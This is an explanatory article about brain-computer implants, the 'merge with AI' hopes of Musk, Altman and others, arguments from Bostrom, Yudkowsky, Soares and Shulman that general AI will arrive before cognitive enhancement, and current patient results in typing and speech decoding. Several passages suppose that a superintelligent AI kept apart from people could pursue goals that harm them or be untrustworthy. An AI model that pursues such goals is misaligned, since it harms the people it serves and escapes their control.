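# Brain implants for cognitive enhancement and general AI: which comes first, and will brains and machines converge?

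## What is meant by enhancing minds with brain implants?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands for a machine, sends signals into the brain, or does both. A brain implant is a BCI with electrodes that surgeons place inside the skull or in the brain's blood vessels. Engineers have built implants mainly for people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor, work a robotic arm or produce text. In a 2026 explainer, the Indian broadcaster NDTV put the number of recipients only in the hundreds.

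Some technologists expect AI to overtake people and want people to keep up by connecting their brains to it. Sceptics forecast that general AI will arrive before any implant that makes healthy people much more intelligent. Many of them also doubt that brains and the artificial neural networks behind modern AI are becoming alike.

### How electrodes read and write brain activity

The human brain contains more than eighty billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. A resting neuron holds a steady voltage across its outer membrane. When enough input reaches the cell, that voltage shoots up and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, called an action potential or "spike", travels down the neuron's output fibre and triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neurons more or less likely to spike. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so they carry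 information mostly through their frequency and timing.

A fine metal tip close to a neuron registers a small voltage change each time the cell fires. An electrode farther away registers only the combined activity of many cells, called a field potential. A computer can use either signal only once a program called a decoder relates it to what the person intends.

*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* illustrates a simple case. Electrodes record 100 neurons in the primary motor cortex, a region that helps to command the muscles, and a decoder converts their firing into the velocity of a cursor on a screen. A linear decoder does this with a weighted sum:

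v = Wr + b

Here r is the list of 100 firing rates at one moment, v is the cursor's velocity (one number for left-right, one for up-down), W is a table of 200 weights and b is a constant offset. A neuron that fires faster when the person intends to move the cursor right gets a positive weight in the left-right sum, and a neuron whose firing is unrelated to direction gets a weight near zero. The rest of the brain can move the cursor only through these 100 neurons.

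To find the weights, researchers need recordings of brain activity for which they already know what the person was trying to do. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes one way to do this with volunteers who have two electrode arrays in the motor cortex. The software logs a spike whenever the voltage crosses a set threshold, counts the spikes fifty times a second, smooths the counts and condenses them into 20 combined signals. A Kalman filter, a standard method that blends each new reading with a prediction from the moment before, then turns those signals into a cursor velocity. Calibration takes two steps. First, the cursor moves to its target automatically while the participant imagines following it, and the software fits an initial decoder to the recorded activity. The participant then steers with that decoder, while the software damps the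 part of each command that is at right angles to the ideal direction.

*Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* describes more advanced decoders, which add artificial neural networks and language models that predict the next word. These decoders still work by statistically matching one person's brain activity to that person's intentions, which does not require a theory of what each neuron is for.

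In stimulation, or writing, the electrode instead delivers pulses of current that cause nearby neurons to fire. Engineers can adjust the strength, frequency, timing and shape of the pulses, but they have far less control over which of the cells around the tip respond. Medicine has used stimulation for decades. Cochlear implants, which date from the 1960s, convey sound by stimulating the auditory nerve rather than the brain itself. Deep brain stimulation reduces the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

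Writing to the brain is in one respect harder than reading from it. A decoder can use any reliable link between neural activity and intention, but a stimulator has to produce activity that the rest of the brain can use. Either the engineers must know the right pattern beforehand, or the brain must learn to interpret the pattern it gets.

### Where the sensor sits

Designers of interfaces face a trade-off because a more detailed signal is riskier to get. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* explains that the skull and scalp weaken the brain's signals, and that a sensor outside them picks up the average of a very large number of neurons. This limits the signal's precision and its bit rate, the amount of information transmitted each second.

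Microelectrodes inside the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, give the most detail because they alone can pick out the spikes of individual neurons. The best-known design is the Utah array, made by Blackrock Neurotech. Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025), in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, credit such arrays with several milestones in controlling computers and robotic arms and in decoding speech. They note that the surgeon must open the skull and cut through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, with a small risk of infection and tissue damage. They add that the materials may degrade and that the decoder typically needs frequent recalibration because the signals drift.

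In electrocorticography, electrodes instead lie on the brain's surface, above or below the dura, without piercing brain tissue. They record field potentials from groups of neurons, less precisely than electrodes inside the cortex but far more precisely than sensors on the scalp. Researchers have also decoded speech from these recordings. The surgeon still has to open the skull, and scar-like tissue can grow around the electrodes and weaken the signal.

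A newer approach avoids opening the skull. Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube, 8 millimetres wide and 40 long, that carries 16 electrodes. According to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, doctors pass it up through the jugular vein in the neck and let it expand inside a large vein next to the motor cortex. It records through the vessel wall, so doctors can place it only where there is a suitable vessel. Chetty and colleagues followed five people with paralysis for up to a year and found the signals largely stable, though the users had to issue just one command, equivalent to a mouse click. The study was small, and some of the researchers work for Synchron.

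The usual method of recording from outside the skull is electroencephalography (EEG), which uses a cap of electrodes on the scalp. It carries virtually no risk of injury, as *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* notes, but eye and body movements contaminate the recording, and a disabled user needs help to set it up each day. *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* puts its resolution at roughly 10 millimetres and 50 milliseconds. A patch of cortex that wide holds many neurons, each of which can fire several times in that interval. Several start-ups are trying ultrasound, hoping for better access without surgery. The people who build sensors disagree about how close to the brain they have to be.

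### Artificial neural networks and general AI

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the output to other units. Training sets the weights. The program compares its output with the desired one, uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps a huge number of times. The early designers took the idea of connected units from the brain, but the likeness is loose, since most artificial units exchange plain numbers and have no spikes, chemistry or living tissue. The language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind.

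General AI means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed threshold. One forecaster may require a system to pass a set list of tests, while another may require it to outperform professionals in nearly every desk job. A looser definition leads to an earlier predicted date. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds. The arguments for merging brains with machines are mostly about superintelligence, because a person needs no implant to keep up with a machine of equal ability.

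### Three goals that people run together

Most research on brain implants aims to restore a function lost to illness or injury. These implants are for people who cannot speak, move or see, and they succeed if users regain some of the abilities other people have.

Another goal is to give healthy people a convenient way to control devices. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), a Wait But Why article that draws on interviews with Elon Musk and others, describes hypothetical users who open car doors, start the coffee maker and turn down the heating by thought. This would save effort but would not make the users more intelligent.

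The most ambitious goal is cognitive enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's memory, reasoning or learning far above its normal level. The forecast that general AI will come first concerns this goal. It could still be correct if excellent medical implants came before general AI, or even a popular consumer device that replaces the mouse and keyboard.

The border between convenience and enhancement is not always sharp. The technologist Ramez Naam, in conversation with Wait But Why, helped to sort access to online knowledge into four levels. At the first, a person thinks of a question and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye, like a web search without the phone. At the second, the person simply knows the answer a second later, as if remembering it. At the third, the delay disappears and the whole internet works like the person's own memory. At the fourth, the person gains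 understanding, so that downloading *Moby-Dick* would leave them with the thoughts and opinions of someone who had read it. Naam considered all four possible in time but expected the last to take very long, if it ever came. The first level is plainly convenience and the fourth enhancement. The middle two would greatly enlarge what a person can recall, but how much they would improve that person's reasoning is an open question.

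Supporters often present the goals as successive stages. Fortune reported that Musk regards medical use as a first step towards a device for the able-bodied. That step is plausible, since a decoder that works for a paralysed user could in principle work for anyone, but regulation makes it difficult. Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* that the US Food and Drug Administration approves an implant only if the benefits far outweigh the risks, and any implant that requires surgery carries a lot of risk. A healthy person with working hands has little to gain from a device that could help a paralysed patient a great deal. Success at reading intended movements also doesn't show anyone how to improve reasoning, which is a different brain function.

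### Where the hope of merging came from

The idea has a long history in science fiction. One of its most influential statements is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), which predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, after which events would move too fast for anyone to foresee. Vinge named four ways this might happen: computers could become superintelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biology could improve the brain directly.

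Vinge used the name intelligence amplification for approaches that build on people and their tools, and he thought it very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, so building on them should be easier than working out what a mind is and constructing one from nothing. The sceptics forecast nearly the opposite. But implants were only a small part of what he had in mind. His examples mostly involved ordinary software, such as chess teams of humans and computers, better tools for artists, and the internet. He was cautious about direct links to the brain. He thought slow ones were feasible and useful to stroke patients, because the brain is flexible enough to learn to use an imprecise connection. He thought a fast link that added to the senses instead of using an existing one would be vastly harder,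 and he doubted that putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would achieve it.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Google recruited in 2012, did much to spread the idea. According to *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile 2026 essay in The Nation, Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the moment when humans merge with machines, and warns that people who decline to upgrade themselves will not have a say for long. Vinge had used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence by any route.

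Musk founded Neuralink to pursue this hope. The company was registered in California in July 2016 and became publicly known the following March, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk’s next company wants to put tiny electrodes in our brains*. Musk told Wait But Why that AI will greatly surpass human intelligence whatever anyone does, and that an AI that remains separate from people may come to pursue goals that harm them. He argued that how closely people can join with AI depends on how fast they can communicate with it, and that typing on a phone with two thumbs is extremely slow. He therefore wanted a much faster link, without which he foresaw people living as something like house cats. Through this link, AI would become a third layer of the mind, alongside the cortex and the older structures that produce emotion and appetite.

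Musk did not support two steps in this argument. The first is that a faster connection would make an AI part of the person and lead it to act in that person's interests. When his interviewer objected that the machine would still think far faster than its user, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem and said only that it was a move in the right direction. The second is that the interface will be ready in time. Musk said that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of a merged interface, so by his own standard the plan fails if general AI comes first by a wide margin.

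Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from a different premise. In his 2017 post *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". He defined merging much more broadly than Musk, to include anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, with phones that direct their owners' attention and feeds that set their mood. Under such a broad definition, the merge is almost bound to happen, but it would not show that anyone had become more intelligent. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026 and, according to NDTV, aims for an interface that does not require a brain implant.

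### Two senses of "converge"

People who say that brains and machines will converge may mean that the two will join, with a person and an AI exchanging signals so quickly and fully that they work as one system. Musk and Altman have this kind of convergence in mind. Whether it happens depends on engineering and on what people choose to do.

The word can also mean that the two kinds of network are becoming alike. This is a scientific claim with two parts. The first is about representation, the pattern of activity by which a brain or a network encodes an input such as a picture or a sentence. As artificial networks improve, their patterns may come to resemble those in the brain. The second is about the learning rule, the procedure by which connections change with experience. Two systems might end up with similar representations even if they learn in quite different ways.

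Neither connection nor similarity between brains and machines implies the other. The linear decoder that moves a cursor is connected to a brain but hardly resembles one. Artificial networks could also come to encode the world just as brains do without being connected to anyone's brain.

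## Why might general AI come first?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book's second chapter compares several routes to a mind far beyond the human level: AI, a digital copy of a human brain, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better-organised networks of people. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence. His reasons amount to five premises:

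1. Brain surgery is risky, so healthy people will accept it only for a very large benefit.
2. Enhancing a healthy brain is much harder than restoring a lost function.
3. People can get most of the benefits of an implant more safely and cheaply by using a computer with their eyes and hands.
4. Sending more information into the brain does little good unless the brain can also process more.
5. A device that did this processing for the brain would itself be general AI.

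These premises give reasons to expect slow progress on implants, but they don't settle which technology comes first, because AI might be slower still. The forecast needs a further premise:

6. Building general AI from scratch is easier than making a living brain much more intelligent.

Bostrom was cautious about timing. He wrote in The Conversation that he had no strong opinion on how long human-level AI would take.

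### Risk, testing and the step beyond therapy

Bostrom listed infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline among the dangers of surgery. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. People buying an enhancement implant would want to improve abilities like these. But the patients were already ill and their electrodes sat deep in the brain, so the result is a poor guide to the effects on a healthy person of sensors on the brain's surface or in a blood vessel. Engineers can also reduce the risk, as the makers of the Stentrode have tried to do by avoiding open surgery. Bostrom accepted that healthy people might volunteer for a large enough enhancement. The danger of surgery can therefore delay implants without ruling them out.

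Testing may cause a longer delay. In *We have to Upgrade*, the entrepreneur McCaleb (2023) argued that people must enhance their minds before they lose control of AI. One reader replied that even a prototype that reliably made chimpanzees more intelligent would probably need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and trials before people could use it, and that no such prototype exists. Another commenter began a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancement but left the field, partly because academic institutions put so many obstacles in the way of research into raising ability above normal. These are individual opinions from a forum, but implants do take longer to test and improve than AI. An AI developer can train a model, find its faults and train a better one within months, whereas a company that finds a fault in an implant may have to operate on its volunteers again.

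Moving from therapy to enhancement is a separate difficulty. Bostrom's examples of therapy included artificial retinas, stimulators for chronic pain and implants that replace severed nerves. Engineers who build such devices know roughly what the damaged part used to do, and they can study healthy people to see what the device should achieve. They have no similar model for a brain that reasons far better than any existing one.

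Carl Shulman (2023) pointed out in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* that much of the variation in human cognitive ability arises during early brain development, for example through genes active then. An implant in an adult comes too late to affect this. This is a biological reason to doubt that implants can raise the ability of the brain itself, but it applies less to a device that leaves the brain as it is and adds outside machinery.

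### What eyes and hands already do

Bostrom observed that nobody needs a fibre-optic cable in the brain to use the internet, because the eye already takes in data at a high rate and a large part of the brain specialises in extracting meaning from it. Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, make the same comparison in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* (2025). They argue that screens already send information from the internet into people's brains, so an implant that merely put data somewhere in the brain would be no improvement. To teach faster than reading does, it would have to fit new knowledge to the user's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and they think scientists are still far from understanding how the brain stores these. They add that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for getting information out of the brain.

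Implants also compare less favorably with phones as AI improves. Any AI model that an implant could reach is also available on a phone, so a buyer gains only the benefit of the closer connection. Better chatbots make both devices more useful by nearly the same amount.

The premise is weakest where people need to exchange information with the machine very quickly. For example, an implant might detect each move a chess player considers and warn her of a blunder before she has finished the thought. With an ordinary computer, she would have to stop and enter the move. Saving a few seconds on one move would matter little, but thousands of such exchanges a day might change how she thinks. Shulman doubted that saving this time would help much, because he believed the main bottleneck was the speed of human thought, not communication.

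### Does the limiting case rule out intermediate devices?

Bostrom argued that a faster inflow of data would do little for thinking and learning unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that makes sense of the data. That machinery includes almost all of the brain, so a full upgrade would amount to what he called a "whole brain prosthesis". Such a device could do everything a brain does and would therefore be general AI. Its makers would then have no reason to implant it in anyone, since, as Bostrom put it, "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone".

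A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives a rough picture of the bottleneck. Suppose that a device takes over steps that used to fill a fraction p of the time a mental task requires, and performs them s times faster. The whole task then goes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the device did its steps instantly, the person would finish 1.25 times as fast if those steps used to take a fifth of the time, twice as fast if they took half, and ten times as fast if they took nine-tenths. A large speed-up is possible only when the device does most of the thinking, and a device that can do most of a person's thinking on most subjects is close to general AI.

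But memory is worth improving as well as speed. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, the podcaster Jim Rutt said that human working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has a capacity of about four to six items, and that human recall is inaccurate. A device that raised working memory's capacity to twenty might let its user solve problems she couldn't have solved at any speed. A device that preserved everything she read might be almost as valuable. Neither device would be general AI, because neither would have to reason.

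Bostrom's limiting case therefore shows only that nobody can complete the whole upgrade without first having general AI. It doesn't rule out narrower, intermediate devices, such as the implants for perfect recall and fast arithmetic that his chapter discusses. His argument against those relies on his other premises: the health risks, the competition from eyes and hands, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the brain.

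Bostrom also argued that "downloading" thoughts from one brain to another would be difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way, without a standard format. A memory implant would face a version of the same problem. Even if the store itself were simple, translating each item into a form that its user's brain could use could be very hard.

*Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world* proposes a way round this. Surgeons would place electrodes in a person's brain, and engineers would connect them to an artificial neural network and train it to predict and write that person's neural activity. The network would learn the private format from examples, so nobody would have to work it out in advance. The paper suggests that the technique might allow people to move their minds gradually onto computers without technology sufficient to create general AI. If so, Bostrom's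 last premise would be false. However, the proposal is openly speculative, and its authors say they are not neuroscientists. Also, a network that perfectly predicted a brain's activity would think only as well as that brain. To improve on it, the engineers would need a further training signal to distinguish the patterns of activity that make for better thinking.

A device that slightly improved a healthy person's memory would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not refute a forecast about implants that make people much more intelligent.

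### Birds, aircraft and shared knowledge

Bostrom's premises describe the obstacles to implants, and a believer in implants could reply that AI faces obstacles just as large. Yudkowsky (2008) had already addressed this in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He expected people to reach greater-than-human intelligence through AI, comparing this to building a 747 from scratch, which he thought would be easier than enlarging a living bird or fitting it with jet engines.

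AI developers face fewer constraints than surgeons who enhance brains, much as aircraft designers face fewer than anyone trying to enlarge a bird. The bird must stay alive and able to fly at every stage, whereas an aircraft designer can ignore feathers and muscle and wreck any number of prototypes. Similarly, surgeons must keep a conscious person healthy throughout, while AI developers can delete a failed model and start again.

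Vinge's argument that evolution had already done the hardest work favors enhancing brains instead. Comparing birds with aircraft can't settle which comes first, because the answer depends on how large an improvement one wants. Breeding a slightly faster pigeon takes less time than designing an aircraft, but designing an aircraft is the better way to carry 400 passengers across an ocean. Yudkowsky was concerned with the larger improvements. The success of language models since 2008 supports him to some extent, because their developers trained them on huge amounts of data without first explaining how the brain produces language.

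He was less certain than the analogy suggests. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), a blog post that appears to reproduce part of his chapter, disclaims strong confidence that "Friendly AI" is easier or safer than augmenting people. Friendly AI meant AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests, which is much harder to build than AI that is merely capable. His doubt was therefore about whether enhancement might be a better plan than safe AI, and unsafe AI could still arrive before either.

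The same post discusses the idea of scanning a human brain into a computer and upgrading it there before anyone develops AI. The computer would have to reproduce every biological accident that affects how the brain works, so it would need far more useful computing power than the brain itself. Hardware that could run the simulation would therefore be more powerful than a brain, and AI developers could use similar machines. Implants need less computing power, but what their makers must learn about the brain may help AI developers first. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a partial understanding of how the brain encodes thoughts would inspire AI researchers before biologists could complete it. Shulman expected that understanding pieces of the brain could lead to AI modelled on neuroscience before anyone managed to copy a particular person's mind. Bostrom also thought that work on copying brains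 would probably contribute to AI.

If they are right, even rapid progress in brain science might not favour implants. An AI developer can borrow a rough idea from neuroscience, test it in software and keep whatever works, whereas an implant maker needs an account accurate enough to work in a particular living brain. The claim remains a conjecture, though, and AI also helps implant research. Artificial neural networks already improve the decoders that turn brain activity into speech, and McCaleb listed AI that assists scientists among the things that could bring enhancement closer. But AI will help most with research when it is nearly general, and by then there may be little time left to finish the implant before general AI arrives.

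### Arriving later and falling behind

Yudkowsky and Soares use a horse instead of a bird. They imagine engineers around 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, trying to build a cyborg horse that could compete with it. They accept that a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car is possible in principle, but deny that anyone could have built one before racing cars or at about the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

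That is a claim about order. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about pace, which is quite different. They ask what good it would do for a person to download experiences and control ten computers by thought if an AI could do the same thing ten thousand times faster while controlling a million computers. The numbers are illustrations and not estimates, but the argument would apply even if the implant came first. It rests on two premises that the case about order does not need:

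7. AI will keep improving quickly after it reaches the human level.
8. The biological part of a human-machine hybrid will improve much more slowly and will hold the hybrid back wherever it still does essential work.

Shulman wrote that the available kinds of enhancement would not let people keep up with general AI for more than "a few weeks or months". He argued that AI research would rapidly improve the machine half of any human-machine hybrid while the human brain stayed much the same, until the hybrid was in effect an AI system. Under Amdahl's law, if a person still does a tenth of the original work at human speed, the hybrid can be at most ten times as fast as an unaided person, however good the machine becomes. An AI that works without a person does not have this limit. The hybrid can exceed it only if the machine takes over the person's share of the work, leaving the person with nothing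 to contribute.

Shulman offered no calculation for "weeks or months", and the figure depends heavily on how fast AI improves itself. If AI took decades to go from human level to far beyond it, an enhanced person could remain a useful partner for much of a career. Other writers rely on slower processes. *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) predicts that AI systems able to copy and modify themselves will evolve and outcompete people, because people use more energy and reproduce more slowly. Bostrom appealed to physical limits, arguing that machines can ultimately process far more information than any biological cortex, however enhanced. Neither argument gives a date, and both would hold even if people kept level with AI for a long time first.

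The forecast that general AI comes first could be right even if the claim about pace is wrong, and vice versa. If a company announced a safe and effective enhancement implant tomorrow, that would refute the forecast and most of Bostrom's premises, but it wouldn't affect the claim about pace. If AI instead reached the level of skilled people and stopped there, the forecast could still be correct, but the claim about pace would be false, since a later implant might put people ahead again.

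Musk's plan fails if either conclusion is true. Other hoped-for benefits require enhancement to come before general AI, but don't require people to keep up with it. Yudkowsky and Soares support research on making people smarter because smarter people might find a way out of the danger that AI poses, even though they could never match a superintelligence. Bostrom thought that enhancement would bring superintelligence sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, but that it would still probably be good to have more competent people in charge of the transition. Shulman thought the main benefit would be better early decisions. For instance, he suggested that interfaces might let American and Chinese leaders check whether the other side was telling the truth about an AI treaty.

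Supporters of merging can object that a person doesn't have to work at a machine's speed to control it, just as a company's owner sets its aims without doing every employee's work. This is a fair reply to the claim about pace, but it also weakens the case for an implant. Shulman argued that an AI trying to help would understand its user perfectly well through speech, and that nobody should give an AI they distrust the power to read from and write to human brains.

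### The case for the hybrid

The opposing case begins with the idea that brains and computers can do better together than either can alone, because each can cover for the other's weaknesses. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one participant argued that a team of people with ever-better AI tools has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed but maintained that the team would still win because, unlike the team, an AI alone would fall below the human level in some areas.

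This argument is strong as long as AI has such gaps. A commenter on McCaleb's post expects a series of "cyborg periods". In each field, people are at first better than AI, then a person working with an AI is better than either alone, and finally the AI is better without the person. Chess has roughly followed this course. Human players with computers once beat the best programs, but today's programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. General AI, by definition, has few gaps left for a person to fill. The chess teams also used screens and keyboards, so their success doesn't show that an implant would have helped.

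A more promising reply is that nobody has to build the whole brain prosthesis at once. An implant that slightly improved attention or memory would be useful in itself, and its users might include the scientists who design the next version. Small gains could then build on one another, as they have in computing. Bostrom's limiting case doesn't rule this out, but the same people could also use their improved abilities to speed up AI, which is why he expected enhancement to hasten superintelligence. Gradual improvement would favour implants only if enhanced people advanced implant research more than AI.

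Money could also change which comes first. Medical implants give companies a reason to develop better electrodes and safer surgery long before anyone sells an enhancement. The boundary between treatment and enhancement is not fixed either, since a device that helped patients with poor concentration might also help healthy people. One commenter on McCaleb's post argued that interfaces have an advantage over other responses to AI because investors can easily see how to profit from them. He suggested a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, supported by advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. According to Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, then head of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, called for a "crash program" in brain technologies so that people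 could keep up with machines. Medical revenue would help much more with making surgery safer than with working out how to improve reasoning.

The technology entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has made the fullest proposal of this kind, which he calls "bci/acc", for BCI accelerationism. He presents it as a branch of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress. In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he compared people beside a superintelligence to ants beside people, and said there was no guarantee that it would respect human rights. He opposed slowing AI down, arguing that a slowdown would fail if even one developer ignored it, which the rivalry between the United States and China makes likely. He also thought that governments might use safety as an excuse for more control, and that delay would leave the underlying problem unsolved. He did not want people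 to accept AI as their successor either. He was more sympathetic to spreading powerful AI so widely that many systems keep one another in check.

McConaghy's own answer is to make people superintelligent as well. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* sets out a path from consumer wearables to a silicon "co-brain", limited mainly by low bandwidth. The plan avoids one of Bostrom's obstacles at the start, since wearables need no surgery. McConaghy also has an answer to Shulman, because he hopes that some of the minds of the future will have grown out of human ones, even if they no longer run on biological brains. He could therefore count a hybrid that becomes almost entirely machine as a success, provided that it began as a person, although it would be a failure for someone who wants today's people to remain equal partners.

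McConaghy does not establish that the co-brain would be ready in time. He thought superintelligence might be only three to ten years away, and his objections to the alternatives explain why he wants interfaces sooner but do not show that more money would produce them. McCaleb was more explicit about the timing problem. He roughly estimated that people would lose control of AI well before they could upgrade themselves. He therefore shared the sceptics' forecast, but he hoped to prove it wrong and was willing both to speed up work on interfaces and to slow down AI. McConaghy gives up the option of slowing AI. A general acceleration of technology would bring both AI and implants forward and might not change which comes first, so his plan works only if interfaces speed up much more than AI does.

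## What can brain implants do for patients today?

At the end of 2026, brain implants let a small number of people with paralysis steer a cursor, type or speak through a computer. Most of them are volunteers in trials, and some of the best results come from a single person. Other implants give blind or deaf people a limited form of sight or hearing.

### From an attempted movement to a moving cursor

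A person with a broken neck may be unable to move her hand, but neurons in her motor cortex still fire when she tries. The injury lies between the brain and the muscles, so a brain implant can pick up the command.

MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026) describes Neuralink's N1 implant, which has 1,024 electrodes spread along 64 threads thinner than a human hair. A surgeon places the implant in the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex because they are too delicate to place by hand and must avoid blood vessels. When the user tries to move her hand, the implant wirelessly sends the recorded brain activity to a computer, where a decoder turns it into cursor movements. She sees where the cursor went and corrects her next attempt.

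Tesla Mag, a French-language site that compiles Neuralink's announcements, reports that users begin by trying to move a hand and within minutes think only about where the cursor should go. The N1 implant sends nothing back into the brain, so users have to watch the cursor to know where it is.

### Cursor control and typing

University researchers reached this point well before Neuralink. BrainGate, a research consortium, reported in 2006 that people with paralysis could control a cursor and a prosthetic hand. In 2017, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* described a 51-year-old woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. She typed about 24 correct characters, or roughly five words, a minute by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard.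 A year later, three volunteers in *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* used an ordinary tablet to browse the web, send email and play a piano app.

Neuralink has since tested its implant on more people. Tesla Mag counts 21 participants as of January 2026, and the company claimed more than 30 by November. Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed with accuracy. By the company's own measurements, able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. One of the hospitals that implants the device has confirmed a more basic result. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes a participant in London who controlled a computer on the day of surgery.

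Typing with a cursor is slow because the user has to move it to each letter. In a 2026 study reported in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, Justin Jude and colleagues at BrainGate used attempted finger movements instead. Their decoder distinguished 30 movements, three per finger, and assigned each to a key on a standard keyboard. A language model then corrected likely mistakes. One of the two participants, a man with a spinal cord injury, typed 22 words a minute, nearly as fast as the average person types on a phone, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. The other, who had ALS, typed more slowly. An earlier BrainGate system, which decoded imagined handwriting, had reached about 18 words a minute.

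*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) reports that the faster typist went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 with practice. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy barely changed, so most of the gain came from the man learning to type with fingers he could not move. This supports Vinge's expectation that a brain can learn to use an imprecise connection.

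Neuralink claims that participants reach up to 40 words a minute when they imagine moving ten fingers, each paired with a letter. Tesla Mag reports that speed without an error rate, so it is hard to compare with BrainGate's result.

### Speech

People normally talk at about 160 words a minute, so decoding attempted speech could be faster than typing. The electrodes go into the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder estimates which phoneme, or basic speech sound, the person is trying to make. Language models are then needed to find the most likely words, because the decoder tends to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. If it cannot tell "p" from "b", for example, a language model will still rate "pass the salt" as more likely than "bass the salt".

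In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words a minute from one participant, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Almost a quarter of the words were wrong. A group in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in another participant, with a similar error rate and a much smaller vocabulary. Neither system was accurate enough for everyday conversation.

Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, removed most of these errors. Their participant was a man in his forties with ALS. Listeners trained to understand him correctly understood about 7 words a minute, and he typed about 6 with a head-controlled mouse. Surgeons placed four arrays with a total of 256 electrodes in his brain. On the first day of use, with half an hour of training data, the system decoded 99.6 percent of words correctly from a vocabulary of 50.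 On the second day, the researchers raised the vocabulary to 125,000 words and accuracy fell to 90.2 percent. Accuracy later rose to 97.5 percent and was still there more than eight months after surgery. He communicated through the system at about 32 words a minute.

The same man later used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). His carers needed about 20 minutes to connect it each day, after which he could use it for up to 19 hours. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute and kept a full-time job.

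The study's headline accuracy of over 99 percent comes from a test in which he read sentences off a screen. In earlier rounds of that test, he reached this level only when he voiced the words, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which tired him less, he managed about 50 words a minute with 96.5 percent accuracy. In his own conversations, he rated 53 percent of sentences as exactly right without correction. He corrected another 13 percent and judged 26 percent mostly right, which leaves about 8 percent that failed. This measure is stricter than word accuracy because one wrong word is enough to make a sentence inexact, and he sometimes ran several sentences together.

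He also steered a cursor by imagining hand movements, although his electrodes were in a speech area. The researchers measured 2.9 bits per second, about a third of what Neuralink reports for its best users. Even so, he could browse the web and take part in video calls.

The 2024 and 2026 papers therefore describe the same exceptional user, not two independent successes. His experience shows that a speech implant can work for nearly two years outside a laboratory. How often one would work that well in other people is still unknown.

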